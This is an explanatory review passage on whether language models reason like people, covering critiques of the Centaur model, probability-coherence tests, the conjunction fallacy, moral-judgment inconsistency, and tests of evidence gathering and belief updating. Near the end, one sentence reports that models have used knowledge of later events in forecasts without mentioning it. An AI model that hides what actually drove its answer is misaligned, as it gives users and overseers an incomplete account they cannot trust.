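If Centaur predicts people by following the task, it should do badly when the task is missing. Xie and Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it still beat the psychologists' models when the prompt described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models without the record of the person's earlier choices. They argue that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a habit of pressing the same key again.

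Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the prompt in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of what happened.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J".

When only the choices were left, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks, and in the other two conditions it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and instead relies on superficial statistical cues.

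A model that predicts people well from key presses alone cannot be using a theory of the task to do so. A low penalty on the full prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the task as people do.

The order to answer "J" is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the rest of the text showed that person pressing other keys, so predicting "J" every time would have been a mistake. A human reader would also soon decide that the participant was ignoring the order, and would predict accordingly.

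Centaur also scored significantly better with the full prompt than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some of what the researchers took away. When *Live Science* published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's creators had not responded to its questions about the criticism. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the magazine that the wider programme "is not refuted", but that Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

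### A wider test of the shortcut

Even without the instructions, a model can often work out the task from the details of each trial. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, therefore separated four kinds of information: the instructions, what the person saw, the feedback they received and their earlier choices. They trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101 and tested them on about 30 experiments with parts of the text missing.

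One condition kept the layout of the text but replaced the details with placeholders. For example, the record of a shape-sorting session would no longer include the big black triangle the person saw or the correct category, R, but it would still include the person's choices. If the models relied only on the layout and the choices, this should have made little difference. Instead, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and fell below chance.

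The researchers also shuffled the order of past trials. This had no effect in a task where each trial was independent, but it did have an effect in a task where a person's earlier responses had determined what came next. A model that uses the structure of the task should show this pattern.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that choice history explains everything. However, the 75.7% may overstate how much the models relied on the missing details. A model that lacked information could assign equal probabilities and score at chance, so a model that scored below chance was confidently wrong, perhaps because text full of placeholders was unlike anything in its training. The models also did not include Centaur itself, although several matched a reproduction of it on participants outside the training data.

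Oh and Gobet found a clearer limit when they tested the models on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. All 14 trained models beat the best model without the extra training on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Size hardly mattered on the familiar experiments, where eight closely comparable models had penalties within 0.028 of each other, but the gap between the best and worst of the eight was 0.244 on the new ones. Much of what the models learned from the extra training was therefore specific to the kinds of experiment in the dataset.

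### Predicting a choice and acting like a person

Another weakness of Centaur's tests is that a model can predict a person's next choice well without playing the game as a person would. Suppose that one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 turns and the other does for the next 50. A person stays with the first machine for 55 turns and then switches to the second for the rest. Predicting that the person will repeat their last choice is correct on 98 of the 99 turns after the first, but a player who always repeated their own last choice would never switch machines.

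Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play a game of this kind, adding its own choices to the prompt in place of a person's. It adapted only weakly after the switch, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama, which had been worse at predicting people's choices, switched more convincingly. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not.

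Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on the second game and found that it scored about as well as people, averaging 54.12 points to their 52.78, and had a similar tendency to explore uncertain options. Both results can be right because they measure different things, and two players can earn the same number of points while making their good choices at different times. The comparison for the first game is less direct, since Namazova and colleagues used data from a simple learning formula instead of human players.

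Good prediction also doesn't show which process produced it, because very different systems can predict equally well. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks without training them on it. Some came so close to Centaur's results that chance could explain the difference. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly objects that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind and behaves very implausibly when given slightly changed experiments or absurd instructions.

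### People also depend on familiar content

Irrelevant details affect people's reasoning even when they know the rule. People take longer to recognise 798 as even than 400, and they often mistake it for odd. Critics often take a model's sensitivity to such details as proof that it is only matching patterns, but this argument wrongly assumes that people reason the same way whatever the details are.

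Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, found that models make some of the same mistakes as people about everyday situations. They extended this work in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which first appeared in June 2026. They gave 142 people and 46 models hundreds of short problems, each with two possible answers. In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The correct answer is that Chicago is still north of Ali. The answer stays the same when a nearby object, such as a painting, replaces Chicago, but people were right on only 58% of such problems with nearby objects, compared with 64% with distant places.

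Some changes had a much larger effect. In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people have to decide whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, as 79% of people said. When stew replaced coffee in the problem, fewer than 1% said it would get colder.

People's mistakes were not just lapses of attention. In a second group, the researchers repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and some wrote explanations defending them.

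The stew problem may exaggerate how badly people reason. A reader told about a stew and a stove will assume that someone is cooking the stew, since there is little other reason to mention the stove. That is a sensible way to read a short story, even though it is scored as wrong. The problem still shows that people's answers depend on content that a strict reading would ignore.

Models and people tended to make mistakes on similar kinds of problems. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best fitted people's, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across 22 combinations of topic and format. The correlation was only 0.40 on problems that differed only in an irrelevant object. The similarity remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency.

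They then looked inside the models at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation, such as "north of" or "south of". Switching off the content heads reduced the match with people much more than switching off the relation heads did. But it also lowered the models' accuracy more, so the content heads may just matter more for these problems overall.

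Like people, these models depend on familiar content, and Studdiford and Lupyan argue that both reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns. The models need not have copied this habit from human writing. When someone turns on a stove to heat stew, the stew is usually on it, and a system that learned this from experience or from accurate descriptions would make the same mistake.

The strongest models also match people less closely. People were right 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. These models did better largely by avoiding mistakes that people make, as the prediction account implies.

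### Comparing the two drops

A model's failure on an altered problem therefore shows neither that it cannot reason nor that it differs from people, unless people have tried the same versions. The tester needs to compare two drops:

Extra drop = (model's accuracy on originals − on altered versions) − (people's accuracy on originals − on altered versions)

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 96% on familiar versions of problems to 80% on unfamiliar ones, while people's accuracy falls from 70% to 58% (invented figures). The model's drop is 16 points and people's is 12, a difference of 4 points. With 100 different problems in each of the four groups, the standard error of that difference would be about 8 points, so the tester could not conclude that the model depends on familiar versions more than people do.

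The choice of scale can change the answer. The model's odds of being right fell by a factor of 6, from 24 to 1 down to 4 to 1, while people's fell by a factor of only 1.7. The model's drop is so much larger in odds because it started near 100%, where losing a few percentage points greatly increases the error rate. The tester should choose the scale in advance, or pick problems on which people and the model start at about the same level.

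The specific errors also matter, not just the size of the drop in accuracy. If the model answers "15 cents" on the $1.30 problem and people almost never do, it has probably applied a memorised method, even if its overall accuracy fell no more than theirs.

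## Comparing a model's reasoning errors with human errors

Suppose two students sit side by side in an exam with five options per question, and each gets 90% of the questions right. If both give the right answer to a question, that is almost no evidence of copying, because each would usually be right anyway. It multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.1. If both choose the same wrong option, copying becomes much more likely. A student working alone would choose that option about 2.5% of the time (a 10% chance of an error, spread over four wrong options), while a copier would always choose it, so the shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 40.

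Shared errors can help test whether a model imitates human reasoning. There are usually many more ways to be wrong than right, so a model that makes the same specific mistakes as people may have learned them from people. But on some questions, many people reach the same wrong answer independently. If 60% of people get a trick question wrong, and 90% of those give the same wrong answer, then a person working alone has a 54% chance of giving it. If a model reasoning independently had the same chance, a match on that question would less than double the odds that it had copied people.

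A model and a person can also make the same error because both work under the same limitation, such as too little information. So matching errors are evidence of a common source only if neither such a limitation nor the question itself would have produced them anyway.

### Probability identities

Some errors show up without an answer key, because a set of probabilities has to fit together. For any two events A and B,

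P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose that 60% of days are cold, 50% are rainy, 30% are both and 80% are at least one of the two. Then 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0. Adding the cold days to the rainy days counts the days that are both twice. Subtracting those days once leaves the days that are at least one of the two, and subtracting these leaves zero. The rule holds for any weather, so it tests whether a judge's estimates are consistent with each other, not whether they are right.

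Psychologists have tested people on many such identities. On the one above, people's answers average close to zero. On others, they differ from the correct value in a regular way. A simple hypothetical judge who pulls every probability towards 50% can reproduce this pattern. The judge reports 0.8 times the true figure plus 10 points, so 60% becomes 58% and 80% becomes 74%.

| Identity (should equal 0) | Plus terms minus minus terms | Judge's result |
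|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 58 + 50 − 34 − 74 = 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 58 + 26 − 74 = 10 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 34 + 26 + 34 − 74 = 20 |

Every answer contains the same extra 10 points. These cancel when there are as many plus terms as minus terms, and otherwise they add up. People show this pattern too, and their deviations are about twice as large when there are two more plus terms than minus terms as when there is one more.

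Such inconsistencies can cost money. At the prices in the second row, the judge would pay 58 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A happens and 26 cents for one worth $1 if B happens without A, then sell a $1 ticket on "A or B" for 74 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the judge loses 10 cents whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for sets of bets like this, known as Dutch books, in the forecasts of three models.

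### Why people lean towards 50%

There are two leading explanations. Both assume that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining cases and counting how many contain the event.

In the noise account, people sometimes misread a case. If they misread a share d of them, an event with probability p will on average seem to occur in this share of cases:

(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = (1 − 2d) × p + d

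With d at 10%, this is exactly the judge in the table.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose instead that people read the cases correctly but know that they have only a few. Their example is a fairground game in which you throw a ball at a coconut on a stick. Suppose you can recall one throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off. Simple counting would make success certain. A more sensible estimate adds some imaginary cases on each side:

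Estimate = (cases with the event + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of real cases and β is the number of imaginary ones added to each side. With N and β both at 1, the chance of a hit is 2/3, the chance of a hit that knocks the coconut off is 2/3, and the chance of a hit that leaves it in place is 1/3. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is worth accepting because the estimates are more accurate on average than those from counting alone.

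With eight cases and β at 1, the average estimate is again 0.8 times the true probability plus 10 points. The two accounts therefore predict the same average estimates for single events and for events joined by "and" or "or". They differ on conditional probabilities, where Zhu and colleagues found that the sampling account fitted people's answers better.

### Four models with the human pattern

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran the identity test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather on a random day in 2025 and half about political or economic developments. All four models deviated from the identities as people do, with larger errors on identities that had more surplus plus terms. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

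They also asked the models each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 50%, as people's do. This is partly because the scale leaves answers that average 2% little room to vary.

The match is poor evidence that the models copied people, because anything that pulls answers towards 50% will produce the same kind of deviations, including ignorance or a habit of caution learned in post-training. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, a judge who answered 50% to everything would show these deviations too, of 0, 50 and 100 points for the identities in the table.

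Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that predicting the next token implicitly carries out the process described by the sampling account, in which the model combines the evidence in the question with prior expectations. Models and people would then share errors because they solve a similar problem in a similar way. Zhu and Griffiths assume that the probability a model states is the one it has inferred, and their results fit the noise account equally well.

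### Newer models make fewer of these errors

Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the pattern was inherent in models that write one token at a time, but results from later models are evidence against this.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5's probability judgements with those Americans had made shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers told GPT-5 to answer as each of 553 participants, giving it the person's age, gender, education and region. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, while people's often did not.

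The researchers also looked for the conjunction fallacy, or rating "A and B" as more likely than A or B alone. People sometimes rated the combination above both of its parts, while GPT-5 sometimes rated it above one part but never above both. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites violation rates from this work of 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people. GPT-5's training text covers the election result, so its probabilities aren't directly comparable with those of people who were still waiting for it, but the rules of probability apply to both.

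The original version of a theory of human judgement based on the mathematics of quantum mechanics evidently describes GPT-5 better than it describes people. It fits GPT-5 well because it rules out the double error. People do make that error, so researchers later revised the theory to allow it.

Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on newly written character sketches. In one, Tomasz is a keen birdwatcher, and the model must judge how likely it is that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. A person might think this more likely than his driving a truck, because the club suits him. On average, Claude, and Gemini at high reasoning effort, correctly rated such combinations as less likely, but an average can hide errors on individual questions.

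People who learn how something turned out also tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. When Jhang told the three models an outcome and asked them to set it aside, they rated it slightly less likely than when they hadn't been told. Removing that instruction raised Claude's rating by about 4 points, so overcorrection may be part of the reason. The models also used background rates almost perfectly on problems that gave them all the numbers, while people often neglect those rates on such problems.

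This improvement may be partly due to textbooks, which discuss the conjunction fallacy at length and could have taught models to avoid that error in particular. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 committed no conjunction errors in English, but about 30% of the time they broke a less famous rule, that a probability should keep moving in one direction as the dose of a cause increases. However, that rule may simply be harder to follow.

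### Judging others for one's own reasoning

A more unusual human error is inconsistent moral judgement. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019) found that people used gender statistics to estimate who was a doctor, then condemned someone else for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared the results with the original human data.

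The first task describes a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. A participant estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, learns that the man (or the woman) recently performed surgery, and estimates again. The participant also estimates how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule then gives the answer that the participant's own figures imply:

P(doctor, given surgery) = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × S)

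Here p is the starting estimate of the probability that this person is the doctor, D is the share of doctors who perform surgery, and S is the share of nurses who do.

Both models came close to the right answer, as did the 294 people in this part of the original research. But people thought that some nurses perform surgery, while the models put the share at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials, which implies that anyone who performed surgery must be a doctor. When Claude gave these shares before the other estimates, it answered 100% all 210 times. When it gave them last, its typical answer was 95%. The order affected people much less.

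In a later experiment, the models did a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant, then some unrelated trivia. They then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent Person X's judgment was on scales from 1 to 7. The median human ratings were 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show the same hypocrisy as humans, but to a greater degree.

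The models' own estimates suggest another interpretation. GPT-4o typically gave a starting estimate of 73% for the man. If half of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery, the formula gives 96% for the man and 79% for the woman, so Person X is right. If half of doctors but no nurses do, it gives 100% for both, and Person X is wrong. People who rated the statement as inaccurate contradicted their own beliefs, while the models' ratings were mostly consistent with the models' own beliefs. This doesn't explain why Claude gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time, but it shows how the same verdict can follow from different reasoning.

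The 2019 paper could also have influenced the results, since it appeared years before either model and the new experiments kept its wording as closely as possible. But if the models had recalled its findings, they should have reproduced the differences between occupations. People condemned Person X strongly over doctors, less over butchers and firefighters, and not significantly over construction workers. The models condemned all of these strongly. This fits better with a general rule against gendered claims about jobs, which a model could learn from ordinary writing or from post-training. Testing new occupations, and versions in which the statistics favour women, would help to separate these possibilities.

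Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) found the same rigidity when they gave more than 20 models and a matched group of people 11 tasks in which two separate causes could produce one effect. Most of the models followed the stated rules more strictly than the people did. People seemed to allow for causes that the tasks hadn't mentioned.

### Asking a model to predict people

If a model's reasoning copied human reasoning, it should easily predict what people will choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles, each faced by at least 15 people. For example, you might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble has the higher expected value (0.5 × $12 = $6), but many people would take the $5.

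When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would nearly always take the option with the higher expected value. Its predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The correlation between its predictions and the actual choices was 0.61. Telling the model to make the choice as a participant gave similar results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

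The models did resemble people when Liu and colleagues showed them what someone had chosen and asked what that person probably wanted. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people also assume that others choose rationally. The models therefore matched how people think about each other better than how they behave. This may be because books and articles contain many explanations of why somebody did something, and editors remove many of the mistakes.

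Simulated crowds show a similar fault. In 2023, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models play many different people answering questions such as what temperature aluminium melts at. With the more advanced models, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer, which a real crowd would not do.

A model can fail to impersonate a person for several reasons. It may not have learned how people err, or it may have learned this and still give the correct answer because post-training rewarded correct answers. The model may also solve the problem through step-by-step reasoning before predicting what a person would say. All of these count against the idea that models reproduce human judgement by default, but they don't rule out imitation elsewhere. Most people would also struggle to reproduce their own biases on request, and the personas described earlier changed models' confidence but not their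 accuracy.

### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

A final score can hide where a model and a person differ. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) uses a game to separate two parts of a decision. The game has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show it 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, without knowing how many, and then has to name the button that usually shows red. The game blocks up to three buttons in each round, so the player can't follow a fixed plan.

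Suppose a player presses A twice and sees red both times, then presses B and sees green. The probability of these results is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 if A is special, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 if B is, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for each of C and D. Each button started with the same 25% chance of being special, so dividing each probability by the sum of all four gives 60% for A, 4% for B and 18% each for C and D. After any set of presses, the best answer is the button with the highest probability. The best way to choose which buttons to press is too complicated to derive, so the researchers trained a program to choose them nearly optimally.

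These benchmarks split a player's shortfall into two parts:

Loss from conclusions = success of the best conclusion on the player's evidence − player's success

Loss from gathering = success of the near-optimal player − success of the best conclusion on the player's evidence

Forty-six people each completed 100 games, and every model played at least 1,400 in a text version. People named the right button about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of people did about 7 percentage points better. More reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions, and some models drew better conclusions than people did. But more reasoning hardly improved how the models gathered evidence, and skilled people were still clearly better at that.

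The researchers then fitted a formula to each player's choices. Part of it describes memory:

Memory after a press = (1 − m) × memory before it + new evidence

At m = 0, the player weighs all the evidence equally. A positive m means the player gradually forgets, so at m = 0.2 evidence from five presses ago keeps only a third of its weight. A negative m means the player gives early evidence more weight than later evidence. In one game, the evidence favoured button C at first and then button A. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b switched to A when it reasoned at length, but stayed with C when it reasoned briefly.

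More reasoning moved most models closer to people on this measure and on how reliably they chose the most likely button. They ended up closer to people than models trained directly on human choices, as Centaur was. The paper's title presents this as alignment with human cognition, but the most successful models had values of m close to 0, which is also the optimal value. Two good players will resemble each other because both are close to the optimum. Good players have more room to differ in how they gather evidence, and the models still differed from people in that respect.

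### Tests of updating that need no human data

A tester can also check whether a model changes its mind coherently, without collecting human answers. Suppose you think a firm has a 60% chance of making a profit, and a report is due tomorrow. If the report has a 60% chance of raising your estimate to 80% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 30%, your expected estimate tomorrow is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60%. If you expected it to be higher, you should raise your estimate today. The expected change in a coherent judge's estimate is therefore zero, which mathematicians call the martingale property.

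*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a regression over many questions:

Change in probability = a + b × starting probability

For a coherent judge, b is 0. A positive b means that high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, so the judge becomes entrenched. A negative b means that the judge overreacts. Noise can also make b negative, because a starting estimate that is too high by chance tends to fall afterwards. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) deals with this by using the estimate from the previous step, whose noise is separate.

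*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier work in which models failed a test of this property on simple artificial data. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when they received new evidence.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the rule that linked the recession forecasts earlier. A model reads, for instance, the track record of a news source. In separate conversations, it gives the chance that a claim is true, the chance that the source is careful, and the chance that the claim is true if the source is careful or careless. If the last three answers imply 74% but the model directly says 80%, the gap is

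ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 0.34

The average size of this gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. It was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also reworded some questions to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Four of the seven models showed clear lasting inconsistency, though it was small in GPT-6.1 Sol.

The direction of the errors is evidence even without human data. Many of the questions were about whether several claims were all true. On one set of these, Haiku's direct answers were too high compared with its other answers, as the human conjunction fallacy would suggest. On another set, Gemini 3.8 Flash's were too low. If these errors came from human reasoning in the training text, both models should err in the same direction.

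Larger gaps went with less accurate answers in every model. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports a similar link in people, but some link is unavoidable because two conflicting answers can't both be right. A model can also be coherent in one respect but not in another. In medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort never significantly broke the rule that a higher stated chance of disease should make a positive diagnosis more likely. But its probabilities for a patient didn't match the average of its probabilities for the possible values of an unknown attribute, such as age. No model was consistently best at matching this average.

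### From similar errors to similar processes

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) borrows a distinction from neuroscience between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the parts that carry it out. Errors shared by models and humans are evidence of a shared procedure only if other procedures would have produced different errors. Estimates that lean towards 50% are therefore weak evidence, because noise, small samples and caution all produce them.

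Different errors also leave open whether a model reasons as people do. In the sampling account, the deviation for each surplus plus term is β / (N + 2β), where N is the number of cases the judge considers. With β at 1, the deviation is 10 percentage points for 8 cases and 0.1 for 1,000. A model with almost no errors could therefore be using the same procedure as people but considering more cases. Its answers do show, however, that it doesn't reproduce people's judgements.

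Similar effort is even weaker evidence that a model reasons like a person. Long division takes more steps when the numbers are longer, so a model and a person could both slow down on the same problems while using different methods. The amount of text a model writes is also a poor measure of effort. In Potash's tests, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. When Potash reworded a question, longer reasoning did not make the same model more coherent.

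All three accounts predict that a model's reasoning will sound human, since the model learned to write from people. The written steps can also leave out what produced the answer. For example, models have used knowledge of later events in forecasts without mentioning it. A tester can change a step and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model is using what it wrote, but a person might still solve the problem another way.

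A stronger test would make the same change for people and models, choosing one that affects one procedure but not another. For example, a tester could show both groups 8 past cases of an unfamiliar event, and then 20. If they rely on those cases as the sampling account describes, with β at 1, the deviation should fall from 10 points to about 4.5. If they misread a fixed share of cases, it should stay at 10. A model whose deviation changed in the same way as people's would have more in common with them than a set of wrong answers.
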